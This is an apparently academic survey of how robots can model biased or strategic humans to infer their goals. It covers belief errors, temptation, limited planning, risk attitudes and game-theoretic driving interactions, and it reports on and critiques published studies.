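Suppose someone steers a cart with a joystick and believes that a full push moves it 1 metre, when it actually moves 2. To stop at a table 1 metre away, they push fully and overshoot. A robot that assumes they understand the cart will infer that they wanted to go past the table. A robot with a correct model of their belief can infer that they were aiming for the table and apply half a push instead. Reddy and colleagues use this idea for shared autonomy. Their system infers which next state the user expects, then takes the action whose real effect comes closest to it, without needing information about the user's final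 goal.

The robot first watches the person do tasks whose objectives it already knows, so that it can infer what they believe. It then looks for the $\hat T$ that makes their actions most probable, while requiring the Q-values to satisfy the formula above. The method could in principle work without known objectives, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the right $\hat T$ too hard to learn.

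A single known task is not enough either. If the person is always trying to reach the table, the robot can explain anything they do by supposing that they think every push leads to the table. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, since a strange belief that explains one will usually fail on another. They also test a restriction on what the person can believe:

$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a'}T(s'\mid s,a')\,f(a'\mid s,a)$$

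Here $f(a'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that someone who takes action $a$ expects the effect of action $a'$. The person may confuse the controls, but they can't expect an effect that no control could produce. Both measures made the estimates of the person's beliefs more accurate in simulation.

In a simulated grid, standard IRL learned the wrong rewards from people with false beliefs, but learned accurate ones when Reddy and colleagues gave it the estimated $\hat T$. They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. This is only modest evidence, because a model with adjustable beliefs has more freedom to fit than one with fixed physics. The system's ability to use those beliefs to assist the players is more persuasive. The method assumes that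 the person's beliefs stay the same, so it suits someone who has practised with a device and still finds it confusing, but not a beginner who improves with every attempt.

### Temptation and ignorance

Some people understand the situation perfectly well but change their minds as a reward gets closer. The discount factor $\gamma$ in an MDP can't describe this. It shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay, so whichever of two future rewards looks better now will still look better later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that this exponential discounting is the only kind with that property.

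Hyperbolic discounting instead divides a reward at delay $d$ by $1+kd$, where a larger $k$ means a more impatient person. With $k=1$ and delays in days, someone prefers \$100 now to \$110 tomorrow, but \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. On day 30, they switch and take the \$100.

People who discount according to this formula may or may not foresee their own change of mind. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive planner, who doesn't, from a sophisticated one, who does. Ignoring noise, suppose donuts worth 10 are three steps away and a vegetarian meal worth 18 is five steps away along the same street. With $k=1$, the meal is worth $18/6=3$ at the start and the donuts $10/4=2.5$, so a naive planner sets off for the meal. Two steps later, the donuts are worth 5 and the meal 4.5, so the planner stops for donuts.

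A sophisticated planner knows this will happen. If a six-step detour avoids the donut shop, the meal is worth $18/7=2.57$ by that route, slightly more than 2.5, so they take the detour. If the detour took seven steps, the meal would be worth only 2.25 and they would go straight to the donut shop. The three people all have the same tastes, but two end up with donuts and one with the vegetarian meal.

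The general version gives each action an expected utility that depends on the delay $d$ from which the person is looking at it:

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}(a)=\frac{1}{1+kd}\,r(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s',a'}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}(a')\big]$$

The person's actual choice follows the Boltzmann formula with $d=0$. The two types differ in how they predict their later action $a'$. The naive planner assumes they will choose it using delay $d+1$, as if they would still measure delays from today. The sophisticated planner uses delay 0, because they will measure delays from the moment they act. To model ignorance, Evans and colleagues average the expected utility over the states the person thinks possible, and let the person revise their beliefs about the state by Bayes' rule as they observe more.

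The robot then infers the rewards, the beliefs, $k$, the amount of noise and the type of planner together. Evans and colleagues tested this on someone who walks towards a vegetarian café but turns into a donut shop near it, although an identical shop was nearer the start. The route is poor whichever place they preferred. The model inferred that the person was either very noisy or naive, and that a naive person must like the café slightly more than the donuts. When a person took a long route to the café and a noodle shop on the way was closed, there was another possible explanation, that they might have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

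In a third test, the person went to the donut shop twice and to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, while a model with noise but no temptation inferred that they preferred donuts. The 0.59 is not much better than even, and it depends on the designer's prior probability that a person's choices are very noisy. The first model is useful here because it leaves the preference uncertain, while the second follows the majority of visits.

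Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café, then asked them to rate explanations for the two café routes. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for the route that ended in donuts, and avoiding temptation highest for the long way round. This supports the claim that people interpret one another in this way, but the experiment could not test whether such interpretations are correct, because the walker was a drawing with no actual preferences.

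The model's designer also judged that the reward before discounting is what the person really wants. A change in the person's tastes when they smell donuts would explain the same behaviour equally well. A robot that steered them past the shop would be helping them if the designer is right, but overruling them if their tastes have changed.

### Planning only part of the way

A person with accurate beliefs and steady preferences may still not think far enough ahead. Suppose someone who needs a key card to use a lift forgets the card on the desk behind them, walks ten steps to the lift, and then goes back for it. Each step towards the lift wastes 2 seconds. If the only alternative at each step was to go towards the desk, the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ gives each wasted step a probability of 0.12, and all ten together a probability of less than one in a billion. A robot using that model would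 consider it more likely that the person wanted something else near the lift.

The Boltzmann model can explain this single oversight only as ten separate mistakes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) attributes the error to planning instead. Its simulated person spends limited effort searching for a plan, carries out part of what they find, and then plans again. Once they have a plan that leaves out the card, all ten steps follow from it.

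The robot keeps several guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When the person acts, it drops guesses that no longer fit and extends the rest only as far as it needs to, which saves computation. It can therefore infer the goal of someone who has to backtrack, or even of someone who never reaches the goal because of a mistake they can't undo.

The benefit of a better planning model can be modest with real people. In Cundy and Filan's Wikispeedia test, adding ready-made skills to the model raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%. Guessing between the two candidate articles would give 50%.

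### Risk and prospect theory

Many people prefer a certain \$100 to an 80% chance of \$130, although the gamble is worth \$104 on average. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, explains such choices by two distortions. People respond less and less to each extra dollar, so the difference between \$1 million and \$1.01 million feels smaller than the difference between \$1 and \$10,001. They also misjudge probabilities, which is one explanation for why people buy lottery tickets.

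Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots a human model based on the later "cumulative" version of the theory. If an action leads to reward $r_k$ with probability $p_k$, the perceived value of the action and the probability of choosing it are

$$R^{\text{CPT}}(a)=\sum_k\tilde p_k\,v(r_k),\qquad P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R^{\text{CPT}}(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta R^{\text{CPT}}(a')}}$$

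where $v$ converts a reward into how large it feels and $\tilde p_k$ is the distorted probability. The second formula is the Boltzmann model again, so the person still errs at random, but now around a distorted value.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices that a typical person values a gain of $r$ at $r^{0.88}$, feels a loss about 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain, and treats an 80% chance of a gain as about 61%. A guaranteed \$100 has a perceived value of $100^{0.88}=57.5$, while an 80% chance of \$130 has $0.61\times130^{0.88}=44$. Prospect theory therefore predicts that people are more likely to choose the guaranteed \$100, which the ordinary Boltzmann model can't predict for any $\beta$.

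In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, Kwon and colleagues describe two tests of the model. In the first, they asked 30 drivers to imagine they were returning a rental car when a traffic light turned yellow. Stopping meant a late fee, while accelerating risked a \$500 fine if the light turned red. They varied whether the light turned red 95% or 5% of the time, whether the drivers knew these odds, and whether they had to answer within 8 seconds.

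Most drivers chose to stop under all these conditions, even when the light turned red only 5% of the time and accelerating was better on average. The ordinary Boltzmann model never gives the worse of two options a probability above 50%, so it couldn't match those choices. The risk-aware model could match them by assuming that drivers overestimate both the chance of a red light and the size of the fine. When the light usually turned red, the two models did equally well.

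Kwon and colleagues compared both models on the same choices they had fitted them to, so the study shows that the risk-aware model can describe these drivers but gives little evidence of how well it would predict new ones. The risk-aware model also has more parameters to adjust. The drivers may not have been biased at all, since someone who dislikes running red lights for reasons other than the fine has a good reason to stop, and the reward function left those reasons out.

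In the second test, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stayed up, but it fell about 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. After ten practice rounds, participants built the stable tower 75% of the time.

A robot using the ordinary model predicted that participants would build the unstable tower, so it reached for the wrong cup and had to undo its mistake. The risk-aware robot predicted that they would build the stable tower, and its teams finished sooner with shorter movements. Participants preferred working with it and rated it more efficient. Their ratings on other questions also favoured it, but those differences were not statistically significant.

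The cup task suits the risk-aware model unusually well, since the safe choice scores only one point less on average. The model's prediction also depends heavily on its parameters. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 20% chance counts as 26%, so the unstable tower has a perceived value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. Prospect theory would then predict that people are more likely to choose the unstable tower, as the ordinary model did. The robot succeeded because its parameters suited these participants, and a designer can't assume that published averages will work as well.

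### Biases as changes to one equation

These models each describe one kind of bias, which makes it hard to say which biases matter most to a robot. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared several of them by starting from the same equation. A fully rational person can work out the value of each state by repeating the Bellman update until the values stop changing:

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\big(r_\theta(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big)$$

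Each bias changes one part of this equation.

| Part of the equation | Bias | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Noise | An average that favours better actions, with $\beta$ setting how strongly |
| Transition probabilities | Wrong sense of control | Probabilities proportional to $T^n$ |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Probabilities proportional to $T\,e^{\omega(r+\gamma V)}$ |
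| Reward | Loss aversion | $\log(1+r)$ for gains and $-c\log(1-r)$ for losses |
| Sum of reward and later value | Caring only about the best moment | $\max\{r,\ (1-\alpha)r+\alpha V\}$ |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | A smaller $\gamma$, or only $h$ steps of planning |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | $(r+V)/(1+kV)$ in place of $r+\gamma V$ |

If a step succeeds 80% of the time, someone with $n=2$ acts as if it succeeded 94% of the time. The formula for hyperbolic discounting differs from the one Evans and colleagues use, so two designers who agree that a person discounts hyperbolically may still predict different behaviour.

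Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias because experimenters can't choose a real person's biases or check an inferred objective against that person's true one. They would have to learn the true objective from behaviour or self-report, which the same biases may distort.

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions each. Leaving any of three states earned a reward, and each of the three rewards had four possible values, so there were $4^3=64$ candidate objectives. The robot observed 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its belief exactly by Bayes' rule. They scored the robot by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the robot gave to the true objective. Lower scores are better, and a robot that gave all 64 objectives equal probability would score 4.16.

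When the robot knew the person's exact bias, biased people were often easier to learn from than rational ones. With 30 steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the robot inferred the objective better than from a fully rational person. Fairly strong optimism ($\omega=3.16$) gave the best results. Chan and colleagues found similar results in a five-by-five grid with slippery ice, holes and two rewards.

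### Why a biased person can be easier to read

Behaviour is informative when people with different objectives behave differently. In the icy grid, a rational person made the same detour to a large, distant reward whether a smaller reward nearby was worth 0 or 1. A person who planned only five steps ahead went for the nearby reward if it was worth anything, so the robot could tell the two cases apart.

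Suppose two people in the tray example have $w=3$ and $w=5$ and always take the route that seems better to them. If they judge the patch correctly, both take the long route and the robot can't tell them apart. If they both underrate the trouble of crossing it by half, they act as if $w$ were 1.5 and 2.5, so the first now takes the short route and the second still takes the long one. But the same bias hides the difference between $w=1$ and $w=3$, because people with either value would now take the short route. Whether a bias helps the robot depends on which objectives it needs to distinguish.

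Chan and colleagues measure how informative a person's behaviour is by the mutual information between the objective and the policy. This is the average reduction in log loss that a robot predicting the objective could get from knowing the whole policy. They prove that in some tasks rational behaviour carries no information about the objective, while noisy behaviour identifies it completely. In their proof, one action earns $\theta$, a positive whole number, and the other earns 0. A rational person always takes the first, whatever $\theta$ is. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\theta})$, which is different for every $\theta$.

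That result assumes that the robot knows the choice probabilities exactly. With $\beta=1$, the first action has a probability of 99.3% if $\theta=5$ and 99.8% if $\theta=6$. If $\theta$ is really 5, the robot would need to observe more than a thousand choices, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 5 over 6.

The clearest example was a driving simulation in which a driver wanted to merge into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The robot knew how many steps ahead the driver planned and had to infer which of four possible weights the driver put on speed. Giving all four weights equal probability would produce a log loss of 1.386.

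| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever weight they gave to speed, so the robot learned almost nothing about that weight. With three or five steps, drivers who cared enough about speed overtook the front car by going off the road, while the others merged. The scores are close to what simple counting would give, which is an average log loss of 0.69 if two of the four weights led to each behaviour, or 0.82 if one weight led to one behaviour and three to the other.

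A second method, which looks for the single best set of weights, gave a similar result. The cosine similarity between its estimate and the true weights (1 is a perfect match) was 0.999 with three steps of planning, 0.940 with five and 0.350 with seven. But Chan and colleagues started the search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck, which a real robot couldn't do.

One suggestion is to train people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots can learn more from them. This might be useful in a simulator but dangerous on a real road, because the informative behaviour in the driving example is swerving off the road.

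The comparison with rational people also favours bias, because it uses the strength of each bias that works best for inference. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The best value of $n$ was 0.1, which describes someone who thinks that a step with an 80% chance of success has only a 53% chance. Psychologists usually use "illusion of control" to mean the opposite error. The study shows that bias need not hide what a person wants, but real biases may not have the strengths that reveal it best.

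### The cost of treating bias as noise

Chan and colleagues then had the robot assume a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=10$, whatever the person's real bias. Its inferences became much worse, sometimes worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior belief. The choice of human model affected the results far more than the type of bias.

Observing someone can leave a robot worse off because it becomes confident in the wrong objective. In the tray example, the robot's initial log loss is 0.69. Suppose the robot sees a short trip by someone who hasn't noticed the patch, but it assumes they have noticed it. Its log loss is then 0.15 if $w=1$ and 1.97 if $w=4$. The average is 1.06, which is worse than if it hadn't observed the trip.

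Similarly, in the icy grid, a short-sighted person goes to the reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away for them to consider. If a robot assumes they compared the two, it concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

The robot can avoid most of this damage with an imperfect model. In many of the simulations, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did far better than one that used the Boltzmann model. The robot also did better if it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, assuming a smaller discount factor for someone who planned a fixed number of steps, or the other way round. But it needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from biased people than from rational ones.

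Real people are harder to model than these simulated ones, who each had one bias of constant strength and otherwise followed the equation exactly. Someone may be short-sighted, optimistic and ignorant at the same time, and may have biases that nobody has described. A designer who doesn't know which bias to assume might try to learn it from data, but the same behaviour may fit several combinations of bias and objective.

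### People who are still learning

All of these models assume that the person behaves the same way throughout. Someone new to a building may take the short route for the first five days, find they hate crossing the wet patch, and take the long route for the next five. The Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ ignores the order of the trips and gives $w=1$ a probability of 0.96. Most human observers would give more weight to the last five days.

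*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what a robot can infer from a person who is still learning what they like. Its example is a film recommendation system whose user tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. The robot sees the user's choices but not the reward the user gets from each one. The paper proves results for two kinds of learner.

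The first makes mistakes at a falling rate. If $r(a)$ is the reward of option $a$ and the person chooses $a_t$ at step $t$, their regret after $N$ choices is

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{N}r(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{N}r(a_t)$$

Regret is how much a person has lost by not choosing the best option every time. A "no-regret" learner may have a large total regret, but the average per choice shrinks towards zero. The robot can guess that the best option is whichever one the person chose last. Its total loss is then at most slightly more than the person's.

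The robot can't reliably learn how much better that option is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating the rewards, there is some no-regret learner for which the method's error doesn't shrink on average. The same limit applies to fully rational people.

The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann formula, with an estimate of the rewards that becomes more accurate over time. This person keeps making occasional, informative mistakes even after they know what they like. The robot counts how often the person chooses each option and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Its average error shrinks as it sees more choices, because the early, badly informed ones become a small part of the total. The robot has to know $\beta$ and also the sum of the rewards, since adding the same amount to every option doesn't change how often each is chosen.

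Both results extend to tasks with several states. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not prove how quickly a robot could learn to reproduce the second learner's choice probabilities, but they offer conjectures. Their theorems concern the long run and apply to learners who improve steadily. Real people may stop exploring too early, and someone who never tries the dry route won't find out how much they would like it.

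### Habit and deliberation

People who have finished learning often stop thinking about the choice at all. The appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* models this as a mixture. If $\nu$ is the probability that the person acts from habit, and $\pi_0$ is their habitual policy, then

$$P(a\mid s,\theta)=\nu\,\pi_0(a\mid s,\theta)+(1-\nu)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}$$

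Ortega and Braun's formula also allows for habit, but in that formula a strong enough reason always overrides it. Suppose someone used to the short route acts from habit on half their trips and takes the short route on 90% of those. With $w=4$ and $\beta=1$, the mixture gives the short route a probability of 51%, close to the 55% from Ortega and Braun's formula. With $w=40$, the probability is practically zero under their formula but still 45% under the mixture. The mixture seems closer to how people behave when they drive to their old office on the first day of a new job, even though they know they no longer work there.

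Under the mixture, a robot learns more when the person acts against the habit than when they follow it. A short trip gives $w=1$ a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.86 under the plain Boltzmann model. A long trip gives $w=4$ a probability of 0.73, close to the plain model's 0.77, because habit alone would rarely lead the person to take the long trip.

The appendix also allows $\beta$ to depend on the situation. A robot that tries to preserve people's power over their own lives would then have a reason to create situations in which they decide well. The parameters of the mixture do not come from data about people. A designer using the mixture for inference would have to find $\nu$ and the habit as well as $\beta$ and the objective, and a habit that happens to suit the person looks the same as a considered choice.

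## People who respond to the robot: game-theoretic models

In the tray example, the person's best route is the same whatever the robot does. But at a narrow doorway that both want to use, whether the person should go depends on whether the robot will, and vice versa. Predicting the person then requires knowing what they expect the robot to do, which depends on what they think the robot predicts they will do, so the prediction becomes circular.

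Game theory studies choices of this kind. Suppose the person and the robot each decide once, at the same moment, whether to go or yield. Going first is worth 2, yielding is worth 0, and if both go, they collide and each loses 4. In the table, the person's reward comes first.

| | Robot yields | Robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| Person yields | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Person goes | 2, 0 | −4, −4 |

If the person thinks the robot will go with probability $q$, going is worth $2(1-q)-4q=2-6q$ to them on average. They should go if $q$ is below 1/3 and yield if it is above. To predict what a fully rational person will do here, the designer must therefore also specify what the person believes about the robot. Game-theoretic models differ mainly in how they specify that belief.

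### Nash equilibrium

A best response is the action that is best for one side given what it expects the other to do. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's behaviour is a best response to the other's. The model assumes that the person is fully rational and that their expectations about the robot are correct.

The doorway game has three Nash equilibria: the person goes and the robot yields, the robot goes and the person yields, or each goes with probability 1/3. In the third, called a mixed equilibrium, going and yielding give each the same expected reward, and they collide one time in nine. The rewards alone don't determine which equilibrium to expect.

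A robot that assumed the mixed equilibrium could never learn from the person's choices how much of a hurry they were in. In that equilibrium, the person's probability of going has to make the robot indifferent, so it depends on the robot's rewards and not on the person's own. If going first were worth 5 to the person instead of 2, they would still go with probability 1/3, while the robot's probability of going would rise to 5/9.

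### When the robot moves first

The circular reasoning ends if one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before choosing. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits and the follower responds. If the robot leads and commits to going, the person's best response is to yield, and the robot gets a payoff of 2. The model assumes that the person is rational, knows what the robot is about to do and takes it as fixed.

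Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a driverless car on this idea. Cars of the time usually predicted where other drivers would go and planned to stay out of their way, which made them timid. If $\xi_R$ is the car's path, $\xi_H$ the driver's path and $r_R$ the car's own reward, their planner solves one optimisation inside another:

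$$\xi_H^*(\xi_R)=\arg\max_{\xi_H}\,r_\theta(\xi_H,\xi_R),\qquad \xi_R^*=\arg\max_{\xi_R}\,r_R\big(\xi_R,\xi_H^*(\xi_R)\big)$$

For each path the car might take, the planner works out the driver's best response. The car takes the path that gives it the highest reward once the driver's response is taken into account. Sadigh and colleagues learned the driver's reward function by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a noisy model of choice, but they planned as if the driver's response would be exactly optimal.

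Sadigh and colleagues' autonomous car merged in front of drivers to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. Sadigh and colleagues report that people in a user study reacted as planned. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) also reports that, in a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward than one that treated people as obstacles.

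That paper describes the driver as "not playing a game", while *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* calls the same approach a leader-follower game. The descriptions are compatible because a follower only has to solve an ordinary planning problem, taking the car's path as given. In *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions Applied on Autonomous Driving*, Dai, Bae and Isele (2023) object that real drivers also try to influence the car, and can't predict its path accurately enough to respond this way.

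The problem raised by the second objection can greatly reduce the robot's reward. In the doorway game, a follower with $\beta=1$ who knows that the robot will go makes the mistake of going too only 2% of the time, so the robot's expected reward is 1.9. If the person hasn't realised that the robot is committed, and goes 40% of the time, the robot's expected reward falls to −0.4.

Solving one optimisation inside another is also slow over long horizons. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) describes how Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by splitting the game in two. A long-horizon game covers strategic decisions, such as whether to change lane, and can represent the human driver's behaviour in more detail. A short-horizon game, with simpler assumptions about who knows what, determines the exact movements. In their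 lane-change example, the driverless car leads by merging or staying in its lane, and the driver then speeds up to keep it out or slows down to let it in.

### Noise and limited reasoning

A quantal response equilibrium keeps the assumption of correct beliefs but replaces best responses with Boltzmann choice. Each side makes errors and knows how often the other makes them. If both go with the same probability $p$ in the doorway game, then

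$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2-6p)}}$$

which gives $p=0.40$ at $\beta=1$. Noise doesn't necessarily leave only one equilibrium. At $\beta=1$ there are two others, in which one side goes with probability 0.85 and the other with probability 0.04. They vanish only when $\beta$ is below about 0.7.

Level-k reasoning drops the assumption that people's beliefs about each other are correct. A level-0 person follows a fixed rule without considering what others might do. A person at any higher level assumes that everyone else is one level below and gives the best response to them. In quantal level-k models, people at level 1 and above choose by the Boltzmann formula instead of always giving the best response.

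Suppose the level-0 robot goes half the time. Going is then worth −1 to a level-1 person, who goes with probability 0.27 at $\beta=1$. A level-2 person expects the robot to go with that same probability, so going is worth 0.39 to them and they go with probability 0.60.

| Model ($\beta=1$ where there is noise) | What the person expects of the robot | Probability that the person goes |
|---|---|---|
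| Mixed Nash equilibrium | It goes with probability 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Robot leads and goes, no noise | It goes | 0 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, both sides alike | It goes with probability 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Noisy level 1 | It goes half the time | 0.27 |
| Noisy level 2 | It goes with probability 0.27 | 0.60 |

The robot's best choice is to go if the probability that the person goes is below 1/3. It would therefore go if it assumed the person was at level 1, and yield if it assumed the person was at level 2. If it goes and the person is really at level 2, it loses 1.6 on average.

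More steps of reasoning don't bring the prediction closer to 0.40. The predicted probability of going is 0.17 at level 3 and 0.72 at level 4, and as the level rises it settles into alternating between 0.04 and 0.85. Designers usually stop much earlier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) stop at level 2 in *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles*, citing an economics experiment in which people usually reasoned no further.

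The predictions also depend heavily on level 0, which the designer has to invent.

| Assumed level-0 behaviour | Level 1 goes | Level 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Goes half the time | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Always goes | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Always yields | 0.88 | 0.04 |

Dai and colleagues model a driver who treats every other car as a static obstacle, while Wang and colleagues model one who keeps to a fixed speed profile, as an inattentive driver might. In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) doubt that real drivers would limit themselves to rules as crude as most of those in use.

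Even if the model has the right level 0, a person may meet someone who isn't one level below them. Two level-2 people at a doorway each expect the other to yield, and without noise they collide every time. Köprülü and Yıldız (2021), in *Act to Reason*, point out that a fixed level can't describe how people adapt to one another's driving. Their simulated driver, trained among drivers of mixed levels, chooses its level at each moment based on the traffic it can see. They report that this gave more realistic results than fixed levels in a simulated motorway merge. The road and starting speeds were based on recordings of real traffic, but all the drivers were simulated.

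Dai and colleagues have the car infer each driver's level and rationality coefficient together, much as a robot can infer $\beta$ and $w$ together. The car also gets a bonus for actions that reduce its uncertainty about the driver. In simulations with one other car, its beliefs were accurate 85% to 87.5% of the time, compared with about 81% without the bonus. The other cars were deliberately programmed not to follow the level-k model, which makes the test harder, but no people took part.

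### What the robot can learn when someone yields

Suppose that going first is worth either 2 or 5 to the person, depending on how urgent their errand is, and that the robot assigns equal probability to both values. If the person yields and $\beta=1$, the robot's conclusion should depend on its estimate of what the person expected.

| Chance of the robot going, as the person saw it | Low urgency yields | High urgency yields | Belief in low urgency after a yield |
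|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

A person who waited despite thinking the way was clear probably wasn't in a hurry. But if they thought the robot was about to go, they would have waited even if they were in a hurry, so the robot learns almost nothing about their urgency.

A robot that always assumes people expect it to yield would seriously misread why they step aside in a busy corridor. If they move because the robot looks as if it won't stop, it will infer that they have plenty of time. If it then goes first more often, people will step aside more often, and the robot will become more certain of its mistaken inference.

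The robot can treat the person's expectation as another unknown. For example, it might start by considering it equally likely that the person gave it no chance or a 90% chance of going. If the person then yields, the probability of the 90% expectation rises to 0.94, while the probability of low urgency rises only to 0.53. In this example, the yield is mostly evidence about what the person expected the robot to do.

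The robot can also learn more about a person by influencing what they expect. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, describes a car that nudges into a driver's lane to test their driving style. At each step, the car earns a reward for reducing its uncertainty about the driver as well as for reaching its own goal. In simulation and in a user study, this worked significantly better than passive observation. The doorway table suggests why. If the robot edges forward so that the person sees an even chance of it going, people in a hurry go 62% of the time and the others 27%. If it plainly waits, nearly everyone goes, so the robot learns little about who is in a hurry. On a real road, nudging into a driver's lane puts them at some risk, which a designer would have to weigh against the better estimate of their driving style.

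### People who care about the robot's outcome

Some people hold doors open even when they are in a hurry. Psychologists measure how much weight someone gives to another person's outcome with social value orientation, an angle $\phi$ that combines the two rewards:

$$g=\cos(\phi)\,r_{\text{self}}+\sin(\phi)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

The person is still fully rational, but they maximise $g$ instead of their own reward. In the doorway game, the person goes only if they are sure enough that the robot will yield, and maximising $g$ changes how sure they have to be.

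| Orientation | $\phi$ | When the person should go |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | Never, since going can't help the robot |
| Prosocial | 45° | If the robot's chance of going is below 1/6 |
| Egoistic | 0° | If the robot's chance of going is below 1/3 |
| Competitive | −45° | Always |

The competitive person cares only about doing better than the robot. A collision harms both equally, so this person doesn't mind one and would go even if the robot were certain to go too. Hardly anyone at a doorway is like that, so a designer who uses such angles needs a separate rule against collisions or a larger penalty for the person who causes one.

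Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) apply game theory to driving in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*. They argue that purely selfish models can't explain why drivers open gaps for merging cars or slow down to let someone turn, and cite studies in which about half of people were prosocial and about 40% individualistic. They also reject the leader-follower model for most traffic, because it is often unclear who leads. Instead, they model each driver as responding to the other repeatedly until neither wants to change, which is a Nash equilibrium. Their program avoids computing each round by solving one combined set of conditions that such an equilibrium must satisfy locally. It keeps the safety constraints separate from the rewards.

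The car estimates a driver's orientation by predicting a path for each candidate angle and comparing it with the path the driver takes. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on recordings of 92 merges on a US highway, against a baseline model in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in lane.

| Model | Squared error in position, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Drivers treat each other as obstacles | 1.00 |
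| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.95 |
| Game with the best fixed orientation for each merge | 0.82 |
| Game with an orientation that the car keeps re-estimating | 0.75 |

The game alone improved the predictions by only 5%, and most of the gain came from the orientation. But the angle may not measure what psychologists mean by orientation. In one merge, the estimate for a driver moved from egoistic to prosocial and back within a few seconds, as the driver dropped back to open a gap and then closed it. People's values probably don't change that fast, so an angle that the car constantly re-estimates may be more like a summary of the driver's recent movements.

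Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, a statistically significant difference. But a driver whose lane is about to end has more to gain from going first. In the doorway game, a prosocial person who values going first at 2 has the same threshold as an egoist who values it at 0.8. A robot that observes this threshold can't tell consideration from lack of hurry unless it knows how urgent the person's errand is.

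The same weighting can also govern the robot's own behaviour. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) gave a car an adjustable "selfishness factor" and had 21 people drive against it in a simulation where the two vehicles had to swap lanes. They tried six settings of the factor, which affected how long both the car and the person took to merge.

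Wang and colleagues combine orientations with level-k reasoning to generate varied opponents for testing automated vehicles. They give an orientation only to level-2 drivers because a level-1 driver thinks the other car is non-cooperative, which they say leaves the orientation undefined. This seems too strict, since someone can step aside for a robot they don't expect to react. In other models, drivers differ in how much risk they accept, as in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, by Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022).

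### When the two sides assume different games

All these models require some agreement between the person and the robot. Sarkar and colleagues call this the problem of common knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, each side is rational and assumes that the other is too. In a leader-follower game, both sides agree on who leads. In level-k reasoning, each side has to be right about the other's level to respond well. A robot and a stranger who meet at a doorway have not agreed on any of this, and if each thinks it is the leader, both will start through the doorway at the same time.

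Drivers can also revise their view of which game they are playing. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) studies how people respond to repeated encounters with a leader-follower car. Sixty-three people took part online, and others drove in person. Each participant shared a simulated road with the car 36 times, across a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. The car earned reward for avoiding collisions and for holding the driver back, and it assumed that the driver wanted the score shown on the screen. Participants first practised alone until they reached expert scores, so that any later change in their driving would be a response to the car rather than a result of growing skill.

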